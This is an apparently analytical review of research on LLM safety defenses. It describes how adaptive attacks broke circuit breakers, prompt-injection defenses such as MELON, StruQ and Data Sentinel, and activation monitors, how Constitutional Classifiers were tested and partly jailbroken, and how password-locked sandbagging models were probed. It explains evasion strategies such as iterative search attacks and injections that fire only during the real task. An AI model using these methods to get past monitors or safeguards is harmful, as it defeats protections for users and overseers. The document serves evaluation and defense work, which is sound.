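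A system can also monitor activations and stop the model when they look harmful. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can evade such monitors by making harmful activations look harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier was almost perfect on single requests but missed much of the harmful text at the end of a conversation, even though the attacks weren't designed to fool it. Anyone who claims that a monitor works in a chatbot should therefore test it on long conversations as well as on attacks designed to evade it.

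### How the circuit-breaker authors responded

Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations before any of these tests, so they can fairly exclude the multi-turn human conversations. That argument doesn't cover the embedding attack, because they had used it themselves as evidence about the worst case.

Zou and colleagues did not narrow their claim about embedding attacks in the version of their paper that NeurIPS published later in 2024, although Schwinn and Geisler had already reported a 100% success rate with such attacks.

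Li and colleagues sent their results to the defenses' developers before publication. They thank Andy Zou, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks, three of the circuit-breaker paper's authors, for assistance and feedback, and Gray Swan for permission to test Cygnet. They don't report that the developers disputed the results or changed their claims.

### A claim limited in advance

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) made a more careful claim about circuit breakers in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To imitate this, they trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the correct answers without the password by editing the models' activations.

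Let h be a model's activations at one layer, and v a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from withheld ones. Their edit is

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

The first two terms remove whatever h contains in that direction, and the last replaces it with t*, the typical value when the model answers honestly. In one small model, this value was −28 without the password and 68 with it, so the edit replaced −28 with 68. They measured success as

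recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

A recovery of 100% means that the edited model does as well as it would with the password. The edit recovered 99% on a model with an ordinary password lock. When Le and colleagues added circuit breakers to the lock, recovery fell to −11%, meaning the edited model did slightly worse than the locked one. More complicated fixed edits recovered at most 2%. The knowledge was still in the model, since it answered well with the password. Le and colleagues think the edits failed because rerouting acts again in later layers each time the model runs, undoing a change made earlier.

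The paper claims only that "the fixed interventions we test are re-broken", not that circuit breakers protect hidden abilities from attackers. It cites the embedding attack by Schwinn and Geisler as one that gets through. The abstract also states which edits the claim covers. However, one heading says that "no fixed map" can undo the defense, which no finite set of tests could show.

Their claim is easy to check because it names the edits and the result those edits failed to produce. Le and colleagues checked it on a second model with circuit breakers, which other researchers had released. When they scored only the answer letter the model chose, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability. But when the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% once they required a coherent answer. The protection was therefore partial even against this one fixed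 edit.

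## Do other defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection show the same pattern?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defenses, including circuit breakers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two of the tests involved jailbreaks, and the other ten involved prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places text in data that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's instructions. The model could then leak a file or delete a document, for example.

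According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and others had already bypassed eight defenses against prompt injection earlier in 2025, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

### Twelve defenses of four kinds

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, and black-box with only the generated text. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether the defenses worked, not how much effort it took to break them.

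For each defense, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. They used gradients only against RPO, a defense against jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack that broke circuit breakers also broke RPO, StruQ and Data Sentinel. For the rest, they used a search attack, in which a language model writes candidate texts, the attacker tries them on the agent, and a second model rates how close each came to the attacker's goal. The first model then uses earlier attempts to write new ones, up to 800 queries. Against detectors, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score.

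The search attack used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel plans. The attacker tries to make the agent take a specific action, such as sending an email to a certain address, so software can check whether the attack worked. The AgentDojo figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which ran on Llama-3.3-70B.

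| Type | Defense | How it works | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | marks the untrusted data so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | adds an optimized instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | disrupts activations tied to harmful answers | 100% |
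| Training | StruQ | trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | does the same for models that act as agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate model to detect attacks | 90% to 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | checks whether the data disrupts a hidden task | every case tested |
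| Secret knowledge | MELON | reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

Nasr and colleagues warn that these rates are not comparable across defenses. They mostly kept each original paper's benchmark, so the table combines different goals, models and attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports lower rates from a retest. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had low rates under fixed attacks but rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. Fixed attacks understated the danger in both studies, but by different amounts.

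### How much did the defenses add?

Detailed results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that prompting defenses weren't very effective even against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, compared with 95% or more for a better attack, but the 1% is for Spotlighting on a model that already had Meta-SecAlign's training. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without.

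The next table compares each added defense with no defense under the search attack on AgentDojo. The query count is the median for successful searches only, so it understates the work an attacker has to do.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
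| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

PIGuard was the most effective defense against the attack on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, was harder to attack with no defense than Gemini with any defense except PIGuard.

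Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate by 28 percentage points. They ran the search only once per scenario and suspect results vary a lot between runs, so this gain may not be real. They also believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test that.

### Which attackers had the developers excluded?

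A high success rate refutes a claim only if the attack stayed within the limits the developers set. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that software correctly labels the untrusted text. The attacker knows the user's request and can put anything into that text, but can't change trusted messages. The paper excludes jailbreaks. The search attack on AgentDojo stayed within these limits, so its 96% success rate counts against the defense. The developers had reported a rate of about 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

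Chen and colleagues concede this in a 2026 revision, where they cite the attack and write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They also dropped the paper's 2025 title, which had called the model "a secure foundation LLM". In the abstract, they now claim that the model is more secure overall than the earlier defense SecAlign against fixed attacks and GCG, and that it loses almost no ordinary ability. The narrowing isn't complete, because in the conclusion they still call the model "robust and powerful enough for secure agentic use".

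The comparison with SecAlign is well supported. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, GCG, an optimization-based attack, succeeded 98.1% of the time with no defense, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, SecAlign stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% with Meta-SecAlign. *SecAlign* (2024) had claimed strong security "even against optimization-based attacks". The 53.8% figure, which several of the same researchers produced, counts against that claim.

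Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, assume a more limited attacker, who can alter the emails, files or websites that an agent retrieves but can't see the language model's inputs or outputs. They tested four fixed attacks, whose success rates averaged about 1% or less on two models and 1.3% on the third. They left out gradient attacks because most agents use commercial models whose weights are secret.

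Zhu and colleagues could object that the search attack went outside their threat model, because it observed the agent's output after each attempt. But Llama-3.3-70B's weights and MELON's design are public, so an attacker could build a similar agent, develop the text on it, and then plant the text where the real agent will read it. The attacker would still have to guess what the user is likely to ask, and Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much this would lower the success rate. They report no reply from any of the defenses' developers.

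### Can a secret prompt serve as a key?

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarizing the retrieved data. The agent's actions should change because they normally depend on the request. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, an instruction hidden in the data probably caused it, and MELON stops the action.

MELON works best if attackers don't know about the second run. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "iterative-adaptive" attackers, who improve an attack through repeated queries, from "defense-adaptive" ones, who know how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues reached a 76% success rate against MELON with repeated queries alone. When they also gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, the search soon found injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and the rate rose to 95%.

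Keeping the design public and hiding only the neutral request might not help much. A different neutral request might have stopped the successful injections that mentioned summarizing. But others were tied to the user's real task and treated every other task as an exception. Those would probably work with any neutral request, although Nasr and colleagues didn't test this.

The word "provable" in the title of the MELON paper refers to a version with n different neutral requests. It averages the similarity between the agent's real action and its action under each neutral request, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected similarity when an injection controls the agent. If μ is greater than θ,

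Pr[missed injection] ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ at 0.7, θ at 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. (The paper gives a slightly lower figure, apparently by mistake.) But the attacker influences μ. An injection that takes effect only during the real task makes the actions differ, which might lower μ to 0.3. The same inequality then limits the chance of catching the injection to about 0.0003, and adding neutral requests makes the detector more likely to miss it. The bound covers only injections that already look suspicious on average, whereas the proof for randomized smoothing covers every change within a stated distance.

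Data Sentinel instead gives a separate model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. The defender can change the key at any time, but an attacker can succeed without knowing it by finding text that diverts the main model while still letting the separate model repeat the key. Reinforcement learning found such text in every case tested. However, the attack's training score included how likely the separate model was to repeat the key, which an outsider couldn't see. The result therefore doesn't show how well the defense would work against an attacker without that feedback.

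### Does the cost of searching over text protect a model?

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues argued in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that defenses for language models might show the same pattern. Attackers have no reason to keep changes to a prompt small, so they proposed limiting the number of model evaluations an attacker can use instead. A single gradient computation can be enough to fool an image classifier, but the GCG attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations. They considered white-box robustness only an aspiration and recommended focusing on grey-box attackers, who can't see the model's weights or key parts of the defense.

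Their best evidence came from a filter for improbable text. GCG produces strings that look like gibberish, and language models assign such strings a low probability. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes

−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold. It blocked nearly every attack string. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to minimize

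(1 − α) × attack loss + α × improbability

but GCG could not satisfy both goals. At α = 0.1, the highest weight they tried before the attack became ineffective, only about 20% of the attack strings passed a version of the filter that checks short stretches of text separately. Attacks on image classifiers usually cope well with combined goals like this. The filter also blocked roughly one in ten harmless prompts.

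They had less success with paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites each prompt before the chatbot sees it. Paraphrasing reduced GCG's success rate against one chatbot from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without an attack string. But Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker who had the rewriting model's weights could make it reproduce an attack string exactly.

There was already reason to doubt that GCG's difficulties reflected a real barrier. Three months earlier, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had reported that the best text attacks failed to find adversarial inputs even when the researchers knew such inputs existed. When a search misses inputs that are known to exist, its failure can't show how hard other adversarial inputs are to find.

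By 2025, the search attack needed at most 800 queries, and successful searches took a median of 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. Computation fell by less than the number of queries did, because each query runs an agent through a whole task, and the attacker also has to run the models that write and rate the texts. If the agent generates 1,000 tokens per run, 800 runs require 800,000 token predictions, which isn't obviously less computation than GCG needs. A search that succeeds after 14 runs requires only 14,000.

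Jain and colleagues had asked whether better text optimizers would appear and remove the defender's advantage. Nasr and colleagues report that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, but attackers can now have language models write the attacks instead. These attacks are ordinary sentences, which a filter for improbable text is unlikely to block. This is an inference from the attacks that succeeded, because none of the twelve defenses was such a filter. The 2025 results undermine the argument that the search takes too much computation, but they do not directly refute the filter's results against GCG.

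The argument for ignoring white-box attackers also depends on the type of attack. Jain and colleagues point out that someone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. That doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the attacker wants to control somebody else's agent. Retraining a private copy of Meta-SecAlign wouldn't affect that agent, but the attacker could use the copy to develop an injection for agents that run the same model.

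Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can rely on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, but not if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. When a claim limits the attacker's budget, the size of the limit matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model it tested, succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% of the time at the largest budget. A claim based only on the smaller budget would have missed most of the risk. Other evaluations set even smaller budgets, such as the limit of at most ten rounds of queries in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

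The number of queries doesn't fully measure the attacker's resources either. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* also used Argon as its strongest attacker, and it treats the attacking model's general ability as an important factor. A figure for 150 queries can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model appears, even if the defended model doesn't change.

### How far do the lessons from image classifiers carry over?

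Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. Measured robustness is still only an upper bound on true robustness, and the bound may be looser for text because automated attacks are less reliable there. Gradient descent finds adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than people do, but Rando and colleagues point out that people still find attacks on language models that algorithms miss.

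Nasr and colleagues tested this in a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them.

That comparison favours people, because many of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning. The competition is good evidence that automated attacks miss weaknesses, but weaker evidence that a skilled person will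 outperform them.

A failed automated attack is therefore hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, claims robustness only to fixed injections, written without reference to the defended model. The paper also reports an adaptive attack, but in most cases its score stayed at zero, which gave no guidance for improving it. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It is open about the limits of its claim, but many of the twelve broken defenses had also stopped fixed attacks.

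Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder, and researchers usually use another language model to do it. Rando and colleagues note that such judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. A defense that filters answers with a similar model can also get a high score because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. Even people may not know whether instructions for building a weapon would work.

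An attack can also exploit a flawed score. In the StruQ test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which didn't show a real weakness, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Prompt injection is easier to judge when the goal is a specific action, so the AgentDojo results are probably more reliable than the jailbreak results for RPO. Even there, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals in the competition.

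Adversarial training, the most successful defense for image classifiers, has been hard to apply to language models. It requires a new attack on each training example, and Mądry and colleagues needed only seven gradient steps for each one. Jain and colleagues noted that a single GCG string could take hours, so they trained on attacks written by people instead. This barely changed GCG's success rate, which was 95% instead of 96%. Meta-SecAlign also trained on simple planted instructions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* finds this kind of training brittle when the examples leave out some attack strategies, which fits Nasr and colleagues' explanation for the failures. Attacks that need only a few dozen queries may make proper adversarial training more practical, but each query still requires a full run of the agent.

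Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain answers. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes even defining what the model must never write difficult. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as progress against typical attacks, not the worst ones.

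### Defenses outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. In most of their scenarios the attack was certain to fail, because the injected text came too late to change the plan. These defenses suit only tasks the agent can plan in advance, so they make the agent less useful.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a simple check outside the model could work. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a chatbot under nine sets of defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defense that worked used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, the defender knew exactly which secrets to protect, and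 the same check would not stop an agent from sending money to the wrong person.

Defenses that restrict an agent's actions cover more of these cases, but they need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them against an attacker who knows the rules the agent must follow. The attacker may forge information about where data came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. Persuading the user would get past a rule even if the rule works as designed.

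## Is a narrower target the right one for deployed models?

The program that checked a chatbot's replies for secrets stopped every leak because the defender knew exactly what to protect. Companies can't list every harmful answer a chatbot might give, but they can limit their claims to the harms they fear most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this openly in 2025, when it aimed to stop one kind of jailbreak in a few dangerous subjects. Several researchers on that project had already tried other ways to narrow the problem in two papers from late 2024.

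### Forbidding a single topic

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested whether defense becomes easy when a model has to refuse only one thing, helping someone build a bomb. They also made success harder for the attacker by counting an answer only if human judges found enough accurate detail in it to make a lethal device, beyond what the attacker's prompt contained. The attacker could read the system's prompts and output probabilities but not its weights, and could spend at most $2,000 on queries.

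Researchers tested seven models with ordinary safety training, three with extra training on known jailbreaks, and six classifiers that screened a model's answers. All 16 failed against at least one kind of attack. A classifier failed if it could block the successful jailbreaks only by also refusing more than 5% of harmless requests. The extra training stopped all 321 existing jailbreaks in the test set, but one attack the researchers wrote by hand still worked in 10% to 60% of attempts.

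Wang and colleagues developed the sixth classifier themselves. It withstood four kinds of attack and blocked 320 of the 321 existing jailbreaks, but the remaining one beat it consistently. They counted this as a failure because they wanted a defense that no attack within their limits could beat, although an average attack success rate of 0.3% would be an excellent result in most papers. They had narrowed the topic but still allowed no failures, and none of the defenses they tested met that standard.

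### Repairing a defense instead of perfecting it

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accepted that some attacks would succeed and studied how quickly a defender could recover. When the operator notices a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it for other harmful requests. The operator then uses these variations to retrain a classifier that screens incoming prompts.

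Given one example of each of six attack strategies, the best version of this method cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% when it also trained on 1,000 variations for each strategy. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

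The altered attacks represented an attacker who adapts, but Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance and didn't tailor them to the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the repair process might find ways to exploit it.

How much protection quick repair gives also depends on how long the attacker needs. If a harmful project needs 200 answers over a month, and the operator notices and blocks the jailbreak within a day, the attacker gets only a few of them. If one answer is enough to cause the harm, the repair comes too late. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend the approach mainly where each failure does little damage. They also assume that the operator can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, which is hard if the attacker has disguised it.

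### Anthropic's choice of target

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) limited both the topic and what counts as a failure. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain.

They start with an attacker who has no scientific training and wants to make such a weapon. This person needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. A jailbreak that works only occasionally, or gives only general information, would therefore be of limited use.

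The defense uses two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Training starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without refusal training uses the list to write example questions and answers. Further steps translate these examples, rephrase them or put them in the style of known jailbreaks. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

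The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so that the system can stop it partway. Because the system can't restart an answer it has stopped, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. If sₜ is the score after token t, the prediction used in training is

(1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. With scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the prediction after the third token is 0.2 at the start of training and 0.9 at the end. Starting with the latest score keeps the early training stable.

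### What the first tests covered

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it alone got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. About 183 people actively participated, and the researchers estimated their total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

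None of the 113 reports they submitted achieved this, although nine got answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report got more than five. Many of the better reports exploited the automatic grading, by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to contain the right terms. The true success rate may therefore have been lower than the reports suggest.

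The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to use it. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons only and tested it automatically. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, a statistically insignificant increase. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

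The paper's abstract reports thousands of hours of human testing and a low refusal rate a few lines apart, but these results come from different systems. The human testers attacked a prototype that refused too often, while the practical version had faced only a fixed set of attacks.

Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model from 3 to 10 February 2025. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants or teams did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

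Anthropic points out that participants had advantages over real attackers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. These are fair reasons to expect a real attack to take longer. But the classifiers alone had not met the limited goal that Sharma and colleagues had set, which was to prevent universal jailbreaks.

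### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not receive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question.

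This cost 50% more, so they added a cheaper first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues average its score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. They train the probe with labels for whole conversations, although a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. To avoid blaming the beginning, they weight the training loss at each position t by

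wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

where zₜ is the averaged score. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight, and the probe can go on treating the first two as harmless.

The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, which combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination did better than either part on a fixed set of jailbreaks, apparently because the two parts made different mistakes. That test can't measure how well the probe would perform against attacks designed to evade it, and such attacks have defeated similar detectors.

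Paid testers attacked four successive systems. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, compute is relative to the last-generation system, and the refusal rate is the share of real traffic that each system would refuse.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Computing cost | Refusal rate |
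|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. In its 2026 post *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the final version would add only about 1% to the computation needed to run one of its models. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured against the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third.

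The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it had been as vulnerable per attempt as the last-generation system, they would have found 3.7 on average. Assuming attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The gap between the final version and the two-stage system could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

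No paid tester found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with "substantial effort and automated tools". Paid testers in a similar program also found no such jailbreak for the final version, but outside experts might still find one.

Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but when they report that nobody found one, they mean that no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six. If it worked consistently, it met their definition of a universal jailbreak, even though they didn't count it as one.

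### How many attempts does the claim allow?

Even a low success rate can leave a model exposed to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and 35 attempts are enough for an even chance. A claim that a defense stops 98% of attacks is therefore of little use for judging the risk from a persistent attacker unless it also gives the number of attempts.

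The formula is wrong if attempts aren't independent. It overstates the danger when a model always fails on the same 2% of requests, and understates it when attackers learn from their failures. In Anthropic's public challenge, all four complete successes came in the last two of seven days. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. Learning is a likely explanation, although participants also needed time to work through the questions, and Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day.

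A company can limit the number of attempts by banning users. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with one account succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. An attacker with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, which raises the probability to 87%. How well bans work therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the company can tell that the same person is behind all 20.

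Bans also affect honest users. At the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests can expect five refusals, enough to be banned under this rule. The risk is probably higher for chemists, since Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions.

Banning the user who found a universal jailbreak also does not stop others from using it from new accounts and succeeding at the first attempt. The operator then has to recognize the jailbreak and block it, as Peng and colleagues proposed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that defeated both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. It recommends that companies monitor queries in batches as well as one at a time.

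### A guarantee from the design of the system

The number of attempts an attacker makes stops mattering only if the chance of success is zero. CaMeL, the 2025 design in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, is meant to make that chance zero for some harmful actions. The model writes the plan as a short program, and a separate interpreter runs it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the system labels data by source and checks each action against a policy before carrying it out.

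Suppose a user asks an agent to email a sales report to the address in a meeting note. An attacker who can edit the note can't make the agent delete files, because the program has no step for that. The attacker can still replace the address, but the label shows that it came from the note, so a policy can stop the email or require the user's approval. This works however persuasive the attacker's text is, and repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

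Like the certificate from randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The labels and the interpreter have to work correctly, and someone has to write a policy that forbids the harmful action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the interpreter for using a restricted form of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

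Some attacks don't need a forbidden action. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still mislead the model about what is important in it. CaMeL also trusts the user, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The classifiers and CaMeL therefore can't replace each other.

### What outside testers found

In a 2026 post, Anthropic says that the new system has "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", but concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers and reports that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

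Both statements can be true. The institute published its findings in December 2025, shortly before Anthropic described the final version of its classifiers. The two organizations also use different measures. The institute calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of categories of harmful request, while Anthropic's test uses eight questions about one group of weapons.

| Test | Attackers | Domain | What counted | Result |
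|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype, 2025 | 183 active paid testers | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | one jailbreak for all ten questions | none found, but 44% of ordinary traffic refused |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 339 members of the public | chemical weapons | one jailbreak for all eight questions | one found, another borderline |
| Anthropic's final version, 2026 | paid testers, 1,736 hours | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | one jailbreak for all eight questions | none found, but one answered at least six |
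| AI Security Institute, 2025 | its own experts | several categories of harmful request | any universal jailbreak, and the time needed to find it | found in every system |

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute also compared two models released six months apart and found that the better protected one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Both results support a claim that attacks now take more effort. But if the weaker model took ten minutes to jailbreak, the better protected one would still take less than seven hours, which wouldn't deter someone planning to build a weapon.

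The improvement is also uneven. The institute found that protection varied widely between models and was strongest against certain kinds of malicious request. Developers put the most effort into preventing the harms they expect to be worst. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a fast classifier to flag dangerous topics such as biology, and runs a more computationally intensive check only on those conversations. Success in those areas doesn't show that a model is protected against requests involving fraud or harassment.

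### Do the limits follow the harm?

The best argument for Anthropic's target is that it matches how the harm would happen. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of a weapon project that takes N steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers were useless, the chance of completing every step would be 0.6ᴺ, which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Stopping universal jailbreaks would then prevent nearly all such projects, even if the model answered many individual questions.

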